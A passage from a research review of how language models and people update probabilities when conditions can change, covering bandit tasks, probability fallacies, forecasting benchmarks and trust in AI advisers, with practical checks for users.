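| Method | Probability that the blue urn is the current source |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, assuming a fixed source | 0.00002% |
| Heuristic that counts only the last three balls | 99.9% |
| Bayes' rule with the true switch rate | 97% |

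The heuristic ignores most of the evidence and breaks Bayes' rule under the model's own assumptions. It still comes close to the correct answer because forgetting the old balls compensates for leaving out the switch rate. If the source were fixed, the same heuristic would be badly wrong. Other errors can also cancel. For example, a model that overestimates how informative each observation is will do better if it also updates too cautiously.

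Replacing a model's own updates with an exact program could therefore remove a helpful error and leave the harmful one. Comparing the program's forecasts with later outcomes would reveal this, but checking the program against Bayes' rule would not.

### Which remedies have faced a switching source

Most of the successes above come from problems with a fixed answer. The table compares them with evidence from sources that switch, including experiments from earlier sections.

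| Remedy | Fixed source | Switching source |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Near-exact posteriors when the prompt gives the probabilities (Filbry and colleagues) | Little difference in *Reflection-Bench*; limited and mixed effects in rock–paper–scissors |
| Instructions | Order effects remain despite an instruction to use Bayes' rule (Cheng and colleagues) | A rule for changing tools greatly improved two strong models (Ye) |
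| Training | Smaller errors in belief (Cheng and colleagues) and fewer premature answers (Sin and colleagues) | Small transformers trained on switching data came close to the ideal (Dudley and colleagues) |
| Running code | Close to the correct posterior (Filbry and colleagues) | No result from these studies |

Ye's instruction to switch after a failure suited a task in which a tool from the wrong group always failed. In the planet task, even the better planet lost 20% of the time, and a model following the same instruction would leave it after each loss. The instruction helps only when a failure is strong evidence of a change, so the user has to know whether that is true of the task before writing the instruction.

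## Whether models err in the way people do

Psychologists have decades of evidence on how people misjudge uncertain and changing sources. If language models made the same mistakes for the same reasons, researchers could use that evidence to predict where models will fail. But "human-like" can mean that a model is about as accurate as people on average, errs in the same direction, or reaches its answers by the same process.

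Identical errors can come from different processes. Suppose two observers see a blue ball from 90/10 urns with a switch rate of 0.20, and both answer 0.40 when the correct answer is 0.69. The first weighs the ball correctly but acts as if the switch rate were 0.07. The second uses the right switch rate but treats the ball as evidence of 2.7 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If the next ball is red, the first observer's answer drops to 0.08 and the second's to 0.29, while the correct answer is 0.25.

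### Fixed and drifting payoffs

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two bandit tasks that people had already played. In one, 45 people chose between two slot machines for ten rounds per game, and each machine's average payoff stayed fixed throughout a game. In the other, 31 people chose among four machines for 300 rounds. The average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, then drifted randomly with a slight pull towards 50.

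A player can explore by choosing at random now and then, or by deliberately trying the options it knows least about, which psychologists call directed exploration. This matters more when payoffs drift, because a machine that has gone untried for fifty rounds may have improved. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues assumed that players tend to choose the machine with the highest score:

score = estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty + bonus for repeating the last choice

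The estimates and uncertainties come from a Bayesian learner that knows how the payoffs behave. If φ is 1, a machine whose average is uncertain by 5 points gets a bonus of 5 points. A negative φ means the player tends to avoid uncertain machines.

In the table, arrows run from less thinking to more. For the first three models, more thinking means that the prompt invited them to think out loud. For o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it means more built-in reasoning. The last column shows how many points a player lost by not choosing the best machine in every round.

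| Player | φ, fixed payoffs | φ, drifting payoffs | Points lost, drifting payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.3 → 0.1 | −8.0 → −10.5 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.1 → 1.7 | −6.1 → −2.8 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.2 → 2.6 | −4.4 → −3.5 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 1.2 → 2.6 | −6.6 → −4.2 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 → 1.1 | −4.2 → −2.9 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
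| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 | −2.5 | 1,532 |

With fixed payoffs, thinking raised φ in all five models whose thinking the researchers could vary. Three of the models moved closer to human behaviour, but DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini overshot and ended up further from it than they had started. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the overall change as a shift towards human behaviour. Exploring more like people also didn't always bring a model's results closer to theirs. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 11.0 points per game without thinking and 15.7 with it, while people lost 11.3.

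With drifting payoffs, thinking greatly reduced the models' losses, and three models lost about as many points as people did. But φ stayed negative in every model, so by this measure even those three did not explore the way people do. All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may explore differently.

### What a fitted parameter can absorb

A model may have a negative φ without avoiding uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also fitted their equation to algorithms whose rules they knew. One of these, UCB, adds a bonus for uncertain options. Its fitted φ was positive, as expected, with fixed payoffs (1.4), but negative with drifting ones (−10.0).

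This is probably because UCB is designed for fixed payoffs. While a machine goes untried, UCB's uncertainty about it hardly grows, but the uncertainty of the Bayesian learner in the equation grows every round. UCB therefore passes over machines that the equation treats as uncertain, so it appears to avoid them on purpose.

The models' negative values may have the same cause. The models were told of "uncertain rewards over time" but not that the averages would drift. Like UCB, they chose the best-looking machine most often around round 50, while people did so at a steadier rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both UCB and the models committed early, as if the payoffs were fixed. If so, the models' main problem was a poor assumption about the source.

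In another check, an algorithm chose at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise took the machine that looked best. It did not use uncertainty, yet its fitted φ was −4.5 when it chose at random in 10% of rounds and 27 at 90%. The human figure also depends on which terms the equation includes. Without the bonus for repeating a choice, φ for people in the drifting task falls from 0.88 to 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero, while the models' values are negative with or without the bonus.

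### Similar scores, opposite weaknesses

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in some rounds, and then names the biased one.

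Each button starts with a probability of 25%. If the first press shows red, the pressed button's probability rises to 37.5%, and if it shows green, the probability falls to about 6%. The optimal agent always presses the available button with the highest probability and names the most probable button at the end. It succeeds in 67.8% of games. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded in about 61%.

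People and models with extended reasoning had similar total losses, but mostly from different kinds of error. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. The models lost 5.1 points on the presses and 2.9 on the conclusion. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 points and the loss from poor presses by 3.0.

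Guiomar and colleagues then fitted people and models with the same equation, whose parameters fall into four families:

- **Memory:** whether early or late results count for more.
- **Strategy:** how closely the presses and the final answer follow the evidence.
- **Choice bias:** any preference for a particular button, or for pressing the last one again.
- **Occlusion awareness:** how reliably the player avoids blocked buttons.

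Extended reasoning usually moved the models closer to people on these parameters. The models weighted early and late results more equally, repeated their last press less, and gave final answers that followed the evidence more closely, though their presses improved less.

One example game resembles the cases of clinging. Around the eleventh round, the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b's choices followed the evidence. With low effort, both its choices and the pattern of its internal activity stayed with C.

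The biased button never changed during a game, so this was a slow response to evidence, not to a switch. The memory parameter is also ambiguous, like the discount factors fitted to coin forecasts, because a player who wrongly expected the bias to move between buttons would look forgetful.

### Judging probabilities

Models can quickly move away from human errors on classic puzzles about belief. Bini and colleagues put ten such questions to models released up to 2024. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one and Claude 3 Opus to four. So even in these older models, progress made answers less human-like on questions about belief but more human-like on questions about preferences.

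*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5's judgements with those that 553 Americans made shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio, or that he would win both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions once for each participant, with that person's age, gender, education and home state in the prompt.

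People rated two results happening together as more likely than one of them (the conjunction fallacy) in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. People rated at least one of two results happening as less likely than a particular one of them (the disjunction fallacy) in 57.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.7%. The probabilities that Biden and Trump would win a given state should add up to 100%. People's sums were off by 25 percentage points on average, while GPT-5's were almost exactly 100%.

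In GPT-5's remaining errors, the tendencies towards the two fallacies had a correlation of 0.97 across simulated participants, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both of the model's errors.

However, such a correlation could arise by arithmetic alone if a model's probabilities for opposite outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose such a model gives Biden a 45% chance of winning Michigan but only a 40% chance of winning Michigan or Ohio, which is a disjunction fallacy. It must then give Trump a 55% chance of winning Michigan and a 60% chance of winning both states, which is a conjunction fallacy. Since the questionnaire covered both candidates, the two fallacies would rise and fall together whatever caused them.

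The comparison also favoured GPT-5. The instructions were to give quick first impressions, but the model ran at its default setting, which includes a medium amount of reasoning.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found a closer match in accuracy between models and people. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. The models also stated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Their final estimates were about as consistent with their own priors and likelihoods as those of 294 people in an earlier study.

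In at least 99% of trials, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule then gives a 100% probability that the person who operated was not a nurse, whatever the prior, so the test could hardly have revealed base-rate neglect. People allowed that some nurses might perform surgery, so their priors still mattered. The order of the questions also affected the models more than people. All 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100% when it stated the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it stated them last.

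The same study found a human-like inconsistency. People and both models criticised someone who said that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. People were milder about similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, while the models condemned those too.

### Predicting people and acting like them

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict individual answers in a dataset of about 26 million responses from more than 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made predictions worse in almost every comparison. Training for reasoning also made them worse. The effects were small, but in the Qwen family the gap grew over four generations.

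This seems to contradict the studies in which reasoning moved models closer to people. Those studies compared overall results and fitted strategies, while Binz and colleagues scored each prediction of a person's next response. Reasoning can raise a weak model's score to the human level while removing the errors that would have helped it predict a particular person's response.

Centaur, the model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's choices better than its base model did, even on new tasks. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* shows why good prediction doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour. Suppose a player switches options once in 100 trials. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a model that followed the rule would never switch.

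In the study's reversal task, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these chances swapped after 50 trials. Centaur outperformed Llama 3.1 70B at predicting another player's next choice from that player's earlier ones. When each model played for itself, Centaur shifted only weakly toward the newly better option, while Llama shifted more clearly. This result shows that Centaur adapted poorly, but not how far it was from people, because the other player was a simple learning algorithm.

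Two comparisons with human data partly address whether models err in the way people do. In a card-sorting test, Centaur both stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones more often than people did. In the four-button task, Guiomar and colleagues found that Centaur models performed near chance. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models, including Centaur, did not consistently keep matching human answers when researchers reworded moral scenarios.

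### From similar behaviour to a similar process

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) argues that different behaviour implies different mechanisms, but that similar behaviour does not imply similar mechanisms. The paper is right about similar behaviour, but its claim about different behaviour is too strong. A model could update just as people do and still answer differently because it assumes a different switch rate.

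A match between models and people can also come from the training data. A model trained on discussions of a famous puzzle may reproduce the typical mistake or the textbook correction without working through the puzzle. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new scenarios. Randomly generated games reduce this problem because a model can't have memorised the outcomes, though its training data may have described the best strategy.

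People in the drifting bandit task also had to remember up to 300 results, while every prompt gave the model a complete list. People who neglect old results may have forgotten them, but forgetting can't explain the same neglect in a model, because the results are still in its prompt. People also tire during a long session, while a model can start each session afresh.

Imannezhad and colleagues tried to make the conditions more equal by showing GPT-5 only its last seven answers. Another way would be to give people a full written record. If they still gave old results too little weight, forgetting could not be the main reason.

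### Which human biases have faced a switching source

Much of the evidence on whether models share human biases comes from questions with fixed answers. The table covers experiments in which the data source can change, including some from earlier sections.

| Human tendency | Tests on models when the source can change | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with an option after it stops being best | Several, with planets, cards and tools | Most models switched less after losses than an earlier human group in the planet task; Centaur made more such errors at cards |
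| Deliberately trying uncertain options | The drifting bandit task | Similar losses for some models, but different fitted exploration |
| Adjusting too little for noise and switch rate (system neglect) | Only indirectly, in demand forecasting | Same direction of error; three of the four models with reported figures adjusted less than people |
| Giving too much weight to recent results | Coins and dice with one switch | None on the same task |
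| Neglecting a stated base rate | No direct test with a stated switch rate | None |
| Conjunction and disjunction fallacies | None | Fixed questions only |

In the experiments with beams, people responded differently to a sudden jump, a slow drift and an increase in scatter. The language model studies above have not tested for this ability. Giving a model the same sequences, with and without a description of how the source changes, would show whether it can make these distinctions and whether it needs the description to do so.

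## Relying on models for forecasts and advice when conditions can change

People who act on a model's probabilities need to know when those probabilities are reliable. The usual check is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still mislead its users when conditions change.

Suppose an adviser estimates the chance that a shipment will arrive late. Half of all periods are calm, with 10% of shipments late, and half are unstable, with 50% late. The adviser always says 30%. This matches the overall share of late shipments, so the adviser is calibrated overall, but the estimate is off by 20 percentage points in every period. If a late shipment costs a firm $100 and a backup supplier costs $40 per shipment, the backup is worth buying when the chance of a delay is above 40%. A firm that trusts this adviser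 will never buy the backup, and in unstable periods it will lose an average of $10 more per shipment than if it had.

The Brier score does penalise this adviser. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The adviser would average 0.21, while one who said 10% in calm periods and 50% in unstable ones would average 0.17. Always saying 50% gives 0.25.

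In real forecasts, too, better calibration doesn't guarantee better accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests models' forecasts of events on the prediction market Kalshi. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 6.0 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for market prices. But its forecasts were clearly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.219 against the market's 0.187.

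### Growth that may break

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested nearly 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on series that grow faster and faster and may then break. Each model forecast five percentiles for each future value. The 90th, for example, is the value the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The researchers scored the whole distribution with a rule that adds up the Brier penalties for every possible threshold. They compared each model's average score with its general capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

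In the simulated epidemics, models saw 60 days of new infections as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Between days 70 and 149, a public-health intervention cut transmission. This was always after the data ended, so the models could not detect it from the prompt. The task resembles the drift step of the urn calculation, in which an observer allows for a switch before seeing any sign of one.

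More capable models gave worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62. In a control where the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, and it was +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A crash alone therefore doesn't cause the problem. (An appendix describes the control's correlation as null, which contradicts these figures, but either way more capable models did no worse.)

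| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy | When the prompt named the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | Weaker |
| Linear growth, then a drop | +0.61 | – |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 | Reversed, to +0.39 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | Crossed zero |
| 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | No change |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | Weaker |

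Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation series because their growth had broken, so these results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The measles test was less selective, using every US state and season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records (1,339 series). Models saw 12 weeks of data from the late-summer low. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64), but this advantage had disappeared by eight weeks, and at 16 weeks they forecast worse (−0.42). Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no significant effect.

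The same reversal appeared in worlds generated by a strategy game, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised. The correlation fell from +0.67 at the shortest range to −0.42 at the longest.

### A few very large misses

The extra error came from the upper percentiles. In the game, the correlation for the 90th percentile alone fell from +0.78 for short-range forecasts to −0.57 for long-range ones, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models detected the growth and projected it further, so their upper percentiles rose while their lower ones did not.

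Suppose there are 100 cases this week and the number doubles every week. Weekly cases will reach 102,400 in ten weeks if the growth continues, but fall to 50 if the trend breaks. One model gives a 90th percentile of 100,000 and another gives 1,000. Under the scoring rule, the penalty is 10% of the gap between the 90th percentile and the outcome if the outcome is lower, and 90% of the gap if it is higher.

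| 90th percentile | Penalty if growth breaks | Penalty if growth lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9,995 | 2,160 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 91,260 |

If growth has more than a 10% chance of lasting, the higher figure is the better forecast, so a high upper percentile is not necessarily a mistake. But growth ended in every simulated epidemic, so a model that gave lasting growth more than a 10% chance was bound to score badly, even if that estimate was reasonable for a series of unlabelled numbers.

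In the measles forecasts at 16 weeks, an average of only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. Most forecasts were therefore too low. The more capable models set higher percentiles and came closer to the right share, but they still scored worse because the score also counts the size of each miss. At this range, three Mistral models averaged penalties of roughly 400 cases, while several more capable models averaged more than 100,000. A minority of very large overestimates must account for most of that difference.

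The measles correlation also depends heavily on those three Mistral models, two of which are the same model under different names. Without them, the correlation shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer significant, though it stays negative whichever developer's models the researchers leave out.

An experiment with four versions of Llama 3.1 gives more direct evidence about the cause because it varied size and post-training separately. Larger size and post-training both made long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics worse. Post-training multiplied the error by at least ten on 41% of series in the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% in the 405-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, it raised the error on the median series by only about 19%.

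In the series with real or simulated numbers, most reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Extended reasoning barely changed the long-range measles scores of three of the most capable models, so it doesn't seem to be a simple fix. All the models date from early 2026 or before, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

### Knowing the subject, and scoring yes or no

Naming the subject helped most with COVID-19, where the prompt gave the country and start date. But the models may have used training data on how the pandemic went in that country, which would not help with a new epidemic. For measles, adding a sentence that identified the numbers only as data on a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

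Models correctly identified the hyperinflation crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, but they can still fail to use such knowledge in a forecast. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but gave that possibility almost no weight in its numbers. It followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. A 10% chance that the growth would last could justify a very high 90th percentile, but not a median like this.

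Tests with only yes/no questions would have missed the problem. More capable models did better on yes/no questions about the game, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. To check whether this result came from a difference between the questions, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' percentile forecasts into yes/no probabilities. On the four quantities most prone to decline, the correlation was +0.50 when the forecasts were scored as yes/no probabilities and −0.51 when they were scored as full distributions.

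On the question of whether cases will exceed 1,000, forecasts of 5,000 and 5 million get the same Brier penalty, which is at most 1. For measles, more capable models did better at each of nine thresholds spread across the actual outcomes. The full score adds up the penalties at every threshold, so these models' extra losses must come mostly from thresholds higher than nearly all the actual outcomes. A hospital deciding only whether to open one more ward might be right to prefer the more capable model, but one that orders supplies in proportion to the forecast could waste a lot of money.

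### Forecasts after news

Merrill and colleagues' models mostly saw bare numbers, but real forecasters also read news that may show conditions have changed. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast from 1,613 pairs of news items and questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast events. Six open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, estimated each event's probability as of the question's opening date and again after reading a later news item. The researchers compared each change in a model's estimate with the change in the Metaculus community forecast.

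The researchers conclude that models often moved in the right direction but not far enough, though the evidence on direction is weak. They classed each movement as up, down or unchanged, and the models' movements matched the community's only 21% to 35% of the time. Random guessing would match about a third of the time. When the researchers instead asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched 49% of the time. The scale may explain part of the poor result, because models rated likelihood from 1 to 10 and could not express a rise from 60% to 63%.

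The evidence on the size of updates is also indirect. The main measure is the squared gap between the model's change and the community's, which doesn't distinguish moving too little from moving too much. The community had also seen everything published since the question opened, while the model was given only one item, so even a Bayesian in the model's position might have moved less. But giving the models the whole sequence of news did not help, and made the two larger reasoning models worse. When asked directly which way the forecast should move, those two also tended to answer that it should not change, which suggests caution.

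Prophet Arena tested stronger models and gave them both news and market prices. In a subset of 100 events, most models gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that later happened. Yang and colleagues interpret this as caution, but a general lean towards "no" would produce the same result. A cautious model should also give higher probabilities than the market to outcomes that did not happen, but the comparison excluded those outcomes.

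Some models were more accurate than the market well before an event, but the market was more accurate in the last three hours, when it responded to news faster. About three quarters of the events were sports, and some markets stay open during play. The models relied on what an automated search found, so they may have lacked the latest information rather than failed to use it.

A forecaster that expected current conditions to last longer than they do would both project growth too far and respond too little to news. These studies are consistent with that explanation, but they used different models and tasks, and none tested it directly.

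### What tournament scores leave open

AI forecasters have nevertheless become very good on average. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which forecast without human help, in a Metaculus contest. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

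The latest gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the result is also consistent with a real lead of five points for either side. Professionals took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The results of the best ten bots are therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary bot will perform.

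The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark, against people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even without good reason. It also notes that the questions in Metaculus's quarterly contests are all short-term, which limits the conclusions. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by people, but its objection about market prices has some support. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A model that stays close to a market price relies on the market's traders to detect a change.

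These scores don't measure how a model behaves just after a switch. Metaculus states that its normal FutureEval tournaments do not require bots to update their forecasts, so a bot can do well without revising an answer. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of questions fall just after a switch and the bots trail by 20 points on those. If they led by 0.78 points on the rest, their overall deficit would be only 0.26 points. Metaculus also runs a tournament in which bots must keep updating numeric forecasts while a question is open. Sorting its results by whether conditions had just changed would show much more about how well bots handle a switch.

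### How people learn from an AI adviser

A user must also judge the model's reliability, which may be unknown and may change along with the conditions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%.

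The first experiment included something close to a switch. For 24 participants, the assistant was right in the first four conversations and then argued for a false answer in the fifth. Their confidence shifted towards the false answer by about 46 points, almost exactly the average shift for all participants whose assistant had been right until then. They had felt least sure about the fifth question, which probably made them easier to persuade. Even so, the assistant's good record did not protect them once it became unreliable. A Bayesian who assumed that the assistant's reliability was fixed could have made the same mistake.

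Feedback does not always change people's stated beliefs either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how often it would be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, they did not change their estimate. Across all trials, they updated on average about half as much as a Bayesian benchmark, but in the trials where they did change their estimate, they updated about 95% as much.

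Some of the unchanged answers may be due to rounding. If someone expects an accuracy of 80% with as much confidence as ten past trials would give, one more success should raise their estimate only to 82%. A failure should lower it to 73%, a change that rounding is less likely to hide. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their answer when the feedback differed more from what they expected. However, the Bayesian benchmark assumes that the AI's accuracy is constant within a task, so it would adjust too slowly if that accuracy had just dropped.

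Knowing the AI's general accuracy may not help much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each saw 160 photographs and estimated how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then recommended "over" or "under", and participants could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, so participants would have done better to copy it. Instead, they moved an average of 7 points towards its recommendation, which raised their accuracy from 62% to 66%.

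Half of the participants received the AI's accuracy figures, but they updated much like the others. They may not have ignored the figures, because both groups ended up with similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, averaging 68% with the figures and 67% without them.

The size of the updates also differed from the Bayesian answer. Given the accuracy figures, a recommendation of "over" is evidence of about 2.8 to 1, which should raise a probability of 2.5% to about 7% and one of 45% to about 69%. People who started near 2.5% moved to 32% on average, while those who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only 8 points. The large jumps may have been sensible if people knew that their extreme first answers were unreliable. The small ones may partly reflect that the AI used the same photograph, so it added less information than an independent witness would. The AI's accuracy stayed the same throughout,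 so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people notice when an adviser gets worse.

### What a user can do

The first step is to ask for a full distribution, for example the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, instead of a single number or a yes/no probability. Merrill and colleagues' results support doing this to reveal a problem, but not to fix it. Comparing the upper percentiles with a hard limit, such as the number of people who could fall ill, should make the worst overshoots easy to catch.

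The user should then check the distribution against an explicit switch rate. In the example of cases that double every week, suppose any break brings them back down to about 50 by the tenth week. The table shows how the forecast for that week depends on the weekly chance of a break.

| Weekly chance of a break | Chance that growth lasts ten weeks | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
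| 0.20 | 11% | About 50 | About 100,000 |
| 0.25 | 6% | About 50 | About 50 |

Users who know the switch rate from past cases can state it in the prompt. Otherwise, they can ask the model what rate it assumed and why. The evidence that stating the rate helps is indirect. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models calculate well when the prompt supplies the probabilities, but no study covered here tested a stated switch rate in a real forecast. When Merrill and colleagues added a vaguer hint, saying that the trend might or might not continue, it did not help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation and helped only partly with house prices.

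Before new data arrive, the user can also ask the model what results would count as a change. This makes it harder for the model to explain away a break afterwards, or to treat one odd month as a lasting change. The evidence for this is again indirect. A short rule for when to switch tools helped two strong models in Ye's experiment, and the small models in EvolveCast did better when asked directly about the effect of the news. A good answer should depend on the noise and the switch rate, as it does with the urns. A model that gives the same criterion for noisy daily sales and a steady annual figure is probably neglecting the difference.

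If the data are numerical, the model can write the change-point filter as code and run it. The evidence for this comes from sources that never switch, where using code brought models close to the exact answer. Yuan and colleagues also point to a 2026 forecasting system by Kevin Murphy that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates it as evidence arrives, instead of adding each news item to a growing prompt. Running the filter with several switch rates shows how much the forecast depends on the rate. If the forecast is nearly the same at 0.02 and 0.10, the exact rate doesn't matter much, but if it isn't, reporting the range between the two forecasts is more honest than reporting either one. Calculating the decision from the resulting probabilities is also safer than asking the model for one, since a model's choices don't always follow from its stated beliefs.

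Finally, users should score forecasts made just after known switches separately from the rest, for the reason shown in the shipping example. Distinguishing a true rate of 50% from the adviser's 30% with reasonable confidence would take about 25 forecasts from unstable periods. Since switches are rare, a user may have to combine several similar series. Until researchers run the full urn test on current models, these scores are the most direct evidence a user can get about a particular model and task.

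Past changes in conditions are convenient test cases, but the model may have learned their outcomes in training. Removing names and dates reduces that risk but also removes knowledge the model could properly use, so events from after its training are better. The test should also include stable periods with a few odd results. Otherwise, a model that reports a change after every surprising result could score best.
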